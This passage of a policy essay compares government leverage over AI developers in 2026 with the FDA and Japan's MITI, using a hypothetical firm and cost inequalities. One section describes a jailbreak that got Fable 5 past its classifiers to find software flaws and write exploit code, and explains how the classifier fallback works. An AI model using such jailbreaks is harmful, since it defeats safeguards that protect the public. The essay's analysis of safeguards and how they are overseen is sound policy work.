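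Permits also face political obstacles. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when it fought the FBI's demand for help opening a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so the legal question remained open. Bernabei and colleagues also ask who would do the checking and how companies could trust the checkers with the information.

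Chips already in use don't have these enclosures, and nobody can add them remotely. Every year without the new hardware, companies buy more ordinary chips, which become more useful as compute needs fall. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the frontier of AI.

An expiring licence also doesn't help if the government always renews it. An official who would never refuse Larkfield a licence may also be unwilling to switch off its data centres. A new administration could set the licences to renew automatically. Sharing control among several countries would make that harder, but they would first have to agree on the rules. For nuclear material, Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal in 1946 to the speech that started serious talks, and four more until the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute came into force.

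Petrie and colleagues hoped that American export controls and demand for better protection of models would get companies to develop the hardware. As an example of such controls, they cited the security requirements in the Diffusion Rule, which the government abandoned the following month.

### Four questions

Those who would use the leverage, those who would limit it to written conditions, and those who think it won't last disagree about four things that evidence can help to settle:

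- whether firms follow guidance because they need a permit, or would have done the same anyway;
- how long the leverage lasts once firms have substitutes and governments change;
- what it does to firms, including which of them can afford to comply and which move away;
- whether firms, courts and the public still accept the regulator's right to decide when it uses permits in this way.

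## Whether firms comply: the US restrictions on AI models in 2026

The best recent evidence on whether AI developers follow guidance comes from four weeks in June and July 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use two of its models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Both companies complied. It is much harder to tell whether any model became safer as a result, or whether Anthropic will keep the promises it made to get the order lifted.

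### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI security at a ceremony on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. He signed the order in private on 2 June. It allowed the government 30 days to review a new model, down from a proposed 90, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

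The order gave several agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework for these reviews. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government could have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners could then have the model before its public release, so a developer that took part could wait well over a month for that release.

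The order also says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence to release a model. But a later section leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department already had the power to control exports and used it ten days later.

### Eighteen days under export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

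The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them about the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays reporting by The Information.

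Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It said Anthropic would need an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick cited export laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report, quotes parts of the letter.

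The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not American users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, while saying publicly that it disagreed with the order.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the controls. On 30 June a third letter withdrew the controls on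 both models, and Fable 5 came back online the next day.

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, the same length as the delay that would have cost Larkfield $0.3 billion.

When the Commerce Department issued the June order, it didn't publish the text or give its reasons, as Just Security, a national security law site, pointed out at the time. Most of what the public knows about the letters' wording comes from reporters who saw copies. The two companies' posts are the fullest primary sources, and both companies had reasons to present themselves as responsible and the restrictions as unnecessary.

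When Anthropic switched off the models, it was obeying a legal order backed by penalties, as most companies would. Its conduct over the next 18 days is more revealing, because no law specified what it had to do to get the order lifted. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told the company the restrictions would end once it had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic had to find out from those officials what would be enough, much as Larkfield did with the hospital test.

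### What Anthropic fixed

The change to Fable 5 was small and specific. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model works alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

Anthropic sets these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests within this margin gives the user answers that the company would have been fairly comfortable giving anyway. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one harmful skill, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of them.

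Anthropic put Amazon's discovery in the mildest category. The technique got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

The company worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist others.

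Officials saw the episode differently. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), they said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. The article added that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had then addressed the concerns. Semafor reported that officials also thought some of the partners with access to Mythos had close links to China. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not address that concern, but the list attached to the second letter would, because it let the government decide who got Mythos 5.

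### What Anthropic promised

In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to do the following, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, which carries a Reuters report:

- look for security risks in the two models and deal with them, without waiting for someone else to report them;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
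- tell the government about any malicious activity.

The commitment on future models matters most for later compliance because it extends the government's influence to models that weren't in the June order. But it doesn't specify how much notice Anthropic must give, which tests the company must run, or whether it must wait for an answer before releasing a model.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. When a new model is a real advance in an area that affects national security, the company will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help the testers. It will report serious jailbreaks quickly and let officials test the fixes. It will also set aside staff and a "significant" amount of compute for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic says the list combines new proposals with nearly two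 years of earlier cooperation on testing, so the export controls don't account for all of it.

The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back. Frenkel and Swanson, who based their New York Times story on a copy of the letter, quote the department as saying that it "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. DW, relying on a copy seen by Reuters, also reports that the department could reimpose restrictions. The letter of 26 June had a similar clause, and Lutnick could also change the list of approved organisations at any time.

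The quoted words mention only reevaluating a decision, but reimposing controls seems to be the only plausible meaning. The clause may not have added much legally, since the department could have claimed the same power it used on 12 June, but it did tie that power to Anthropic's promises. The EPA needs a long proceeding to cancel a pesticide registration, while the events of June suggest that the Commerce Department can impose controls with just a letter.

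Anthropic also kept consulting officials after it no longer needed a licence. When it announced on 30 June that the controls had ended, it said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

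OpenAI received a request rather than an order. While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

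OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. He hoped a wider release would follow a couple of weeks later. According to The Decoder, Lutnick then phoned Altman and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off, even though senior officials already knew about the limited launch.

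Lutnick had been less demanding about his own department's action. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, later told Congress that the June restrictions on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

OpenAI's preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol began on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. About 20 partners had access, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and didn't think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

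The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, ran further tests on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with the release. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

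This is about as close as real events have come to the version of the Larkfield case with no clause 7. Officials made a request, the company followed it, and there was nothing in writing to challenge in court. But OpenAI, unlike Larkfield, didn't need a licence by law, and the executive order said that its framework created no such requirement. OpenAI instead faced the risk that the Commerce Department would suddenly require a licence, as it had done to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

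Larkfield's invented figures illustrate why a company might give in. Larkfield loses about $17 million for each day without its licence, so a 13-day delay costs it $0.22 billion. If it launched without waiting and the government then blocked the model for 18 days, it would lose $0.3 billion. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of a block is above 72%. But on 26 June nobody knew that Fable 5 would be back within a week, since the controls applied "until further notice". If Larkfield expected a 60-day block, it would lose $1 billion, and a 22% chance of a block would be enough to make it wait. The government probably made its threat stronger by leaving the end date open.

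The calculation also assumes that a company that cooperates will be left alone, and Anthropic's experience gave companies reason to doubt this. It had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, heard no objection, and lost the model three days later. OpenAI may have concluded that informal talks weren't enough and that it needed explicit approval from several agencies.

### From the review framework to the December deadline

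The voluntary framework was due at the start of August. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished it on time, or nearly so, but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has followed it. Even a company that wants to comply may have to keep asking officials what they expect, which gives those officials more influence than they would have if the framework were published.

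The think tank argues that the controls on Anthropic work as an implicit threat to every other developer, and says it is "certain" that OpenAI took note of them. "Certain" is too strong for a claim about a company's motives, but OpenAI very likely did notice, especially after Lutnick's phone call.

The heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. AP reported that it covers internal controls and a board committee at each company, as well as an external auditor.

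Less than a week later Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new body called the Super Intelligence Force. The Force then set a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors. A promise with no legal force had therefore gained a deadline within a few months, although Congress had passed no legislation. Signing the accord required very little of the companies, whereas hiring an auditor and letting it inspect their records costs money and may expose problems. The deadline will therefore test compliance better than the signing ceremony did, but at the start of December it was still some weeks away.

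In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made a statement about firms that do not "cooperate". Companies had reason to take it seriously, because in March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down over limits on military use of its models. That designation could keep federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, and the company sued. The framework is unpublished, so developers have no reliable way to look up what cooperating involves.

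No one has reported that any of this pressure since July involved a particular permit. It seems to depend on companies remembering June and expecting to release another model soon. That fits what Parrillo heard from firms that stayed on good terms with the FDA for the sake of their next application.

### What the two cases can prove

The evidence that firms comply is strongest on release timing. The government's request almost certainly delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. Altman wrote on the day of the preview that OpenAI had been planning an open launch and was limiting it because the government had asked. OpenAI also complained about the delay to its customers and staff, which suggests that it wasn't blaming the government for a delay it wanted anyway, as companies sometimes do.

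Officials can make a developer more cautious, but companies might have released such models in stages without any pressure. Anthropic had done so in April, when it gave an earlier version of Mythos to a limited group because it thought the model's hacking skills made a wider release too risky. About 200 firms had access by early June.

There is little evidence on safety for either model. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that "they" are extraordinarily strong. If "they" means both sets, the government's own testers may have thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick's letter had treated as a danger. Anthropic's statement also doesn't show how much the new classifier improved on the old safeguards. When OpenAI's preview began, the company described its safeguards as its most robust yet, and it had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000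 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the full release, treats all three versions of the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. That rating describes what the models can do, so it doesn't show what two weeks of government testing changed.

CAISI could settle some of this by publishing its test results. The day before GPT-5.6's full release, it published a 21-page report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), but it doesn't appear to have published anything similar on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Even knowing how often CAISI's testers got past Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change would help.

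The department might not want to publish the results, because a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers and companies may share more if they know that officials will keep them private. But a success rate alone would help an attacker very little, and without one the public has to trust a company that wanted its product back on sale and a department that wanted to show its intervention had worked.

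There is also no good comparison. No American developer is known to have refused a request of this kind, so nobody knows what the government would have done next, though quiet refusals could have gone unreported. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, and its makers didn't need the US government's permission. Its release is a reminder that delaying an American model doesn't delay everyone else's. But CAISI found its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so it is too weak to show what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online.

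That two companies complied within days suggests developers take these threats seriously. Otherwise, at least one would probably have tested them, given what was at stake for each. But both cases came within the same month, under the same Commerce Secretary, and concerned the same worry about hacking. They show that the government can get a developer to delay a release and accept testers, though not that it could get one to make an expensive change, such as rebuilding its data centres or giving up a profitable product.

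### Whether drug companies keep their promises to the FDA

Anthropic's new classifier was working before the government lifted the controls, but the company has to keep its promises about future models after already getting what it wanted. Nobody has a record of how AI developers behave in that position, though drug companies have been in it for decades.

The FDA often approves a drug while questions remain about rare side effects or the right dose for children, for example, and the company agrees to study them after the drug goes on sale. The FDA had little power to enforce most of these agreements until Congress strengthened its authority in 2007.

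The FDA's figures from before the change show how slowly drug companies began the studies they had promised, but not how many promises they broke. In a notice of March 2006, the FDA counted 1,231 unfinished studies, of which companies hadn't started 797, or 65%. The count left out completed studies, and the FDA classed those 797 as "pending", which meant they weren't yet behind schedule.

A fairer method is to follow all the studies from one period. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) did this for 614 studies that companies had agreed to or that the FDA had required in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed about 54% of the studies, about 25% were under way or delayed, and about 20% hadn't started.

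That is well below the near-total compliance before approval that one of Parrillo's interviewees described, although an interview and a count can't be compared directly. The drop still fits the inequality. After approval the company is already earning V, and the FDA would have to take a drug away from patients to punish a late study, so a company that understands this will set r very low.

Some studies are missing for reasons other than bad faith. Patients may not want to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Some studies become unnecessary because another study answers the question or a better drug comes along. A study of children's doses may also need ten years, so being unfinished after six doesn't always mean it has failed.

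The record looks somewhat better when the promised study is the main evidence that the drug works, as under the FDA's faster route for serious illnesses, where the company has to run a trial after approval to confirm the benefit. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 278 such approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022). Trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those, or about one in eight of all the approvals, had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. Some of the other approvals were recent and their trials were not yet due, so the final share could be higher.

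Congress responded at the end of 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants this kind of approval. A company can still run the trial slowly, but it can't put off starting until after approval, when the FDA has lost most of its leverage. The same approach would suit AI. An official who wants Larkfield to run the hospital test should ask for the results before granting the licence, and treat a promise to run the test afterwards as worth perhaps half as much as the results.

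Anthropic may comply better than the drug companies have, because it releases new models several times a year and the Commerce Department has shown that it can act overnight. The FDA needs a long proceeding to withdraw a drug. But drug companies also return to the FDA with new products, and that hasn't been enough to make them finish all their old studies.

It will also be much harder to tell whether Anthropic has broken its promises. A drug company promises a specific study, usually with a schedule, and the FDA posts its progress online, which is how outsiders could count the 614. Anthropic promised to work "diligently" with the government and to provide a "significant" amount of compute. Those terms are vague enough that Lutnick could decide at any time that the company had fallen short, and the company could just as easily dispute it.

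## How long the leverage lasted in Japan

The American restrictions of 2026 ended within weeks, so they can't show whether a regulator keeps its influence over firms for years. Japan offers the closest long-term test. From 1950 to 1964, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided who received foreign currency for many imports, and firms needed more currency every few months. MITI also advised these firms on matters such as how much to produce, which writers on Japan call administrative guidance. The law usually didn't require firms to follow this advice. MITI kept giving it after the currency controls ended, so one can see how much the currency had mattered. One steelmaker also openly refused to comply, which no American AI developer is known to have done.

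Johnson (1982), in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, argues that the government's industrial policy played an important part in Japan's growth. But Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, reply that politicians seldom gave MITI the means to make firms do anything they didn't want to do.

### From the currency budget to a bale of cotton

Japan was short of dollars after the war. The government fixed the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar, but a dollar cost more than 400 yen on the black market in the 1950s, so firms wanted more dollars at the official rate than the country earned. A law of December 1949 put all foreign currency in the hands of the government, the central bank and authorised banks. Okazaki and Korenaga (1999), in *The Foreign Exchange Allocation Policy in Postwar Japan*, explain how a firm then got some of it:

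1. Every quarter, and later every half-year, MITI estimated how much currency the country could spend on imports and drafted a budget. A council of ministers that included the prime minister made the final decision.
2. The budget put each product on one of two lists. Firms could import anything on the automatic list until the money for the whole list ran out. Each product on the allocation list had its own sum of money.
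3. For each product on the allocation list, MITI announced who could apply, the deadline, and the criteria it would use to divide up the sum.
4. The firm, or a trading company buying for it, applied to MITI. If MITI approved, it issued a certificate for a certain amount of currency, valid for four months.
5. An authorised bank approved the import and opened a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the foreign supplier.

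The certificate worked as an import quota, since the amount of currency divided by the price determined how much the firm could bring in.

MITI set the foreign currency budget for raw cotton by estimating demand for cotton goods, then calculating how much the mills would have to produce and the cotton and dollars needed to produce it. The budget therefore included MITI's view of how much the industry should make. When MITI advised cotton spinners and steelmakers to cut output in early 1958, it backed up this guidance by cutting the foreign currency for their raw materials. The amount fell by about 16% for steel's raw materials, from $68.5 million to $57.4 million, and by 5% for raw cotton.

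These cuts hit a whole industry at once, so no official had to punish a particular firm. That would have been harder, because MITI had published its criteria, partly to protect itself from members of parliament who kept asking for currency for particular companies. Okazaki and Korenaga checked whether MITI followed its own rules in wool spinning. They found that a firm's exports and equipment explained at least 93% of the differences between firms' allotments in every half-year from late 1953 to 1960. If MITI had cut one large firm's allotment as a penalty, that percentage would probably have been lower. But the figures cover only wool, and they wouldn't show a threat that worked, because a firm that gave in would have received its normal share.

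### The warning to the cotton spinners

The best-known threat of this kind dates from the spring of 1952, when Japan's textile mills were producing more than they could sell. *Political Economy Analysis of Significant Roles of MITI in Japan's Industrial Policies* (Song, 2022) describes how MITI advised the industry to cut output temporarily. MITI also mentioned informally to about ten firms that, if they refused, there might be no foreign currency for their next month's raw cotton. According to Song, the guidance solved the surplus without directly breaking the antitrust law that the American occupation had introduced.

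This is very close to the official's remark to Larkfield. The spinners also had good reason to take it seriously, since they imported nearly all their cotton and the government had already restricted the foreign currency they needed to buy it once, in 1937 (Okazaki 2022).

But the evidence is thin. Song relies on Johnson for the story, and Okazaki and Korenaga list raw cotton among the products that the government moved from the automatic list to the allocation list in or after 1953. If cotton was still on the automatic list in the spring of 1952, MITI had no individual allotments to withhold, although it could have threatened to introduce them.

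Miwa and Ramseyer trace a broader version of the claim, that only cooperative spinners got foreign currency in the 1950s, to a 1965 book chapter. They call it misleading at best. The law required spinners to register their spindles, the rods that twist fibre into yarn, and MITI divided the currency by the number each firm had registered. MITI never stopped firms from running unregistered spindles. Those firms bought cotton from firms that had imported it, and by the time the government freed cotton imports in 1961, hundreds of tiny firms were making nearly 15% of the industry's output.

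This resale market gave even a large spinner an outside option. In Okazaki and Korenaga's price data for 1955, raw cotton sold in Japan for only about 6% more than it cost to import, compared with 87% more for wool. A spinner that lost its whole allotment that year could have bought cotton in Japan for about 6% extra, as long as the other spinners weren't all trying to do the same. So V − U in the inequality was much smaller than the industry's dependence on foreign cotton suggests.

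The large spinners may also have wanted to cut output. In 1956 they asked MITI to reduce cotton imports to support the price of their products, and MITI did. They asked again in early 1957, and MITI refused because their profit margins were already rather high. A spinner gains when they all cut output, but it gains even more if only its rivals do. MITI's warning in 1952 may have helped the ten firms trust each other to cut. That would be a real effect, but a much easier one to achieve than making them do something that was bad for all of them.

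### Sumitomo's extra steel

By 1965 firms could import most raw materials without an allotment, but steelmakers still needed MITI's permission to import coking coal for their blast furnaces. The government was keeping Japan's coal output at 55 million tons a year to safeguard the country's energy supply, according to *Adjustment Policies in the Japanese Coal Mining Industry*. Miwa and Ramseyer give another motive, that mining villages helped keep the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in power.

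Demand for steel fell, and in early 1965 the six largest producers, including Sumitomo Metals, discussed cutting output together. On 12 July their presidents agreed to limit production from July to September to 90% of its rate between the previous October and March. They couldn't enforce this private agreement, and it could have led to prosecution under antitrust law, so they asked MITI to back it. The legal scholar Frank Upham gives MITI a more active role, saying it had asked the industry in June to organise a cartel.

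Sumitomo was unhappy with its share because it had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others. It wanted the limits to cover only steel sold in Japan. It went along at first, calling this an emergency measure, and kept negotiating. In November, with nothing settled, it announced that it would stop cooperating.

MITI ordered Sumitomo to cut production to the level the other five firms wanted. On 19 November the vice-minister, Sahashi Shigeru, announced that MITI would use its legal powers to limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal. Johnson quotes him as calling it "utterly self-centered" of businesspeople to want a favourable environment from the government without being told what to do. Sumitomo replied that the firms should agree on cuts among themselves, and that it intended "immediately to file suit" if MITI punished it.

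Sumitomo could say this because it had two months' supply of coal in store. It planned to produce 10% more than its quota. If MITI gave it only enough coal for the quota, Sumitomo would draw a tenth of a month's supply from its store each month, so the store would last 20 months. Miwa and Ramseyer roughly calculated that MITI would have had to cut Sumitomo's coal by a third to empty the store in six months. Sumitomo claimed that it could survive even that by importing pig iron, the metal that blast furnaces produce, because pig iron imports needed no permit.

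MITI always gave Sumitomo all the coal it needed for its quota. In early December 1965 it said it would consider leaving exports out of the limits, and the two sides settled in mid-January. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for October to December by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry took only the other 33,000 tons off Sumitomo's quota for the next quarter.

By August 1966 demand had recovered, and Sumitomo wanted to end the limits it had accepted in January, but its rivals refused. Sumitomo's president announced that the company would not comply if the industry kept the limits into October. Within a week MITI decided to end them a month early.

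### Who won

Most writers in English thought that MITI had won. Miwa and Ramseyer quote Johnson as writing that MITI held firm and Sumitomo backed down, though he also noted that the company got a larger export quota. In support of this view, Upham says that the other steelmakers treated Sumitomo as an outcast, and that by December its president was visiting their presidents to promise his cooperation. In return, Sumitomo got a wider choice of base period for its next quota, which Upham describes as a minor concession. He also thinks the company would probably have lost in court, because the law on imports was so vague that Sumitomo could hardly have shown that MITI had broken it.

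Miwa and Ramseyer's account, including its figures for coal and steel, relies on reports that three Japanese newspapers, the Asahi, the Mainichi and the Nikkei, published during the dispute. Miwa and Ramseyer accuse the scholars who disagree with them of mistaking MITI's face-saving press releases for facts. Their own sources have a similar weakness, since Sumitomo had a strong incentive to tell reporters that it could outlast a coal shortage. But the company's claim about pig iron isn't needed to explain the outcome. Sumitomo asked for exports to be excluded from the limits, and MITI excluded them two months after the company rebelled.

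Miwa and Ramseyer have the better case on whether the threat worked. Sahashi had publicly staked MITI's reputation on it, as Schelling recommended for making a threat credible, but MITI still gave way on exports. Sumitomo also made concessions, accepting limits on its sales in Japan and a smaller quota to make up for the 33,000 tons. As far as the reports show, MITI gave it no coal for its extra output, which was arguably a mild version of what Sahashi had threatened. This didn't hurt Sumitomo because of the coal in store.

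Miwa and Ramseyer go too far when they suggest that currency didn't matter to MITI at all. They say that, as far as they know, MITI had not used its power over currency and trade to enforce an unrelated policy before mid-1965. Yet in 1958 it cut the currency for steel's raw materials to support its guidance on steel output. They could answer that raw materials are related to output, but so was coking coal in 1965. The newspapers might also never have heard about a private warning that a firm obeyed in the 1950s.

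Johnson writes that revolts like Sumitomo's were among the most sensational events in postwar politics but weren't routine. This could mean that most firms were afraid of MITI, or that MITI seldom asked for anything they strongly opposed, as with the cotton spinners. The Sumitomo dispute alone can't settle which it was, but it does show what a firm could get by refusing.

### After the import controls

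Foreign pressure ended the currency system. In the autumn of 1959, the International Monetary Fund and members of the world trade agreement, GATT, criticised Japan for restricting imports when its economy had recovered. In June 1960, the cabinet adopted a plan to free about 80% of imports within three years (Okazaki 2017, *Development state evolving*). The table shows how much money MITI still allocated product by product, using Okazaki and Korenaga's figures.

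| Budget period | Allocation list | Automatic list | Automatic list as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 1954 | $931 million | $141 million | 13% |
| Second half of 1956 | $1,969 million | $513 million | 21% |
| First half of 1960 | $1,459 million | $1,000 million | 38% |
| Second half of 1962 | $774 million | $2,380 million | 75% |
| Second half of 1963 | $705 million | $2,860 million | 75% |

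The government abolished the currency budget in April 1964 and put the remaining controlled products under ordinary import quotas. Passenger cars stayed under quota until October 1965, by which time Japan was already exporting them.

The system lasted about 14 years, but the leverage may have weakened sooner. In a comment printed with Okazaki and Korenaga's study, the economist Shinji Takagi points out that in the late 1950s the government routinely added money to the budget when spending reached the ceiling. He doubts that the quotas were still holding firms back by then. A firm has little to fear from missing its share if it expects the government to find more dollars when the money runs out.

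In 1963, MITI tried to replace the leverage it was losing by proposing a law that would have let it intervene in mergers and cooperation between firms in cars, special steel, petrochemicals and other industries. It wanted to merge Japan's carmakers into a few groups before foreign cars arrived. The finance ministry, the financial world and the largest opposition party didn't support the bill, and parliament rejected it. The carmakers didn't merge as MITI had planned.

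Guidance still worked in some cases. The steel limits of 1965 and 1966 lasted more than a year, even though most imports were already free of controls, because five of the six firms wanted them. In the early 1970s, when Arab countries cut oil supplies, Japan's refiners agreed on lower output and fixed prices, and asked MITI to make all of them comply. They followed MITI's instructions and were criminally convicted for doing so.

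MITI had much less success when a firm didn't want to follow guidance. The oil refiner Idemitsu refused to keep to its industry's production limits at about the same time as Sumitomo. A 1962 law still gave MITI power over new refineries, and the industry's trade association asked it to make Idemitsu comply. MITI pleaded and negotiated but never threatened, and by September 1966 it had given up the limits. A senior MITI official had told parliament in 1962 that using its power over refineries for other purposes would be "undesireable" (Miwa and Ramseyer's translation).

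MITI could also offer makers of car parts and other machinery cheap loans from a state bank and tax relief if they fitted into its plans for cutting costs. According to research cited by Okazaki, this scheme led to better parts and higher productivity. But a firm could turn such offers down. In the mid-1950s the shipping company Sanko Steamship announced it would take no more government loans because they came with controls it didn't want. It raised money privately and became the fastest-growing company in its industry.

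### What AI shares with postwar Japan

MITI's leverage depended mostly on scarcity. It could influence firms by controlling their access to foreign currency while dollars were short, but this became harder as exports grew. AI chips could also become less scarce, because production may eventually catch up with demand and more efficient training reduces the number a developer needs. A regulator could keep release permits scarce for much longer, because only the government can lift a legal ban on releasing models without one. But the United States has no general licensing law for models, so it had to use export controls on Anthropic.

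A firm's reserves also affect how soon a shortage hurts it. Sumitomo had two months of coal, which gave it as long as 20 months to argue. A developer with a hundred thousand working chips can keep training models for years if the government refuses it new ones, although it will gradually fall behind. But it can't stockpile permission to release models it hasn't built, so Larkfield would run out of time sooner in a dispute over a release licence than in one over chips.

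Model releases involve **repeated dealings** with the regulator, since frontier developers launch several models a year. Chips involve fewer, because American developers can buy them for use at home without a licence. Japan's experience suggests that repetition doesn't always favour the regulator. Sumitomo got most of what it wanted in January 1966 and used the same tactic seven months later. If Larkfield skipped the hospital test once and still got its licence, it would set r lower the next time, and so would every developer that heard about it.

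Frontier AI has few firms, as Japan's steel industry did. MITI could see which of the six steelmakers exceeded its quota, so the chance of detection (d) was close to 1, but each steelmaker was large enough to fight back. In cotton, MITI faced hundreds of small mills and couldn't even enforce the registration of spindles. The US government can watch a handful of leading American developers fairly easily. Foreign developers and companies that adapt open-weight models are more like the unregistered spinners, since they can take customers from the developers that comply.

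**Political backing** is the least certain of the four. MITI still controlled coal in 1965 because the government wanted to protect the mines, and it used that control in a dispute about steel. It asked parliament for new powers but didn't get them. The American chip controls survived the change of president in January 2025 because politicians in both parties want to limit China's access to computing power. The safety terms that the Biden administration attached to chips and federal land lacked that support and were soon dropped. An official could use the chip controls to get a model tested, but few politicians would defend that use if a developer resisted as Sumitomo did. Japanese courts later ruled against MITI when it used its trade powers for a purpose that the law didn't cover.

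The comparison fails in several ways. The Japanese government held the dollars and gave them to domestic firms, whereas private companies make and sell AI chips, and the American government mainly controls where they go. MITI could also measure compliance in tons of steel. Whether a developer has tested a model properly is much harder to measure, so d would be lower for a careless hospital test than for 88,000 extra tons of steel.

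The biggest difference is in what the officials wanted firms to do. Cutting output raised prices for every firm that took part, so MITI was often helping an industry do what most of its firms already wanted. A safety test costs each developer money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Some requests to AI developers may still work like the steel limits. If every developer has to wait three weeks before a launch, none of them loses customers to a rival that launched early, and they may welcome a regulator that makes the others wait. But Sumitomo defied the steel limits because it had new plants and foreign buyers, and so lost the most by complying. The developer with the best unreleased model would also lose the most by waiting, and its model is probably the one the regulator most wants to test.

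## What permit leverage does to firms

Sumitomo could measure how many tons of steel production it lost because of MITI's guidance. Anthropic and OpenAI lost sales of models that had only just launched or hadn't launched yet, so nobody knows how many sales they would have made. The restrictions also affected companies that needed nothing from the regulator, including the developers' customers and rivals.

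### Delay

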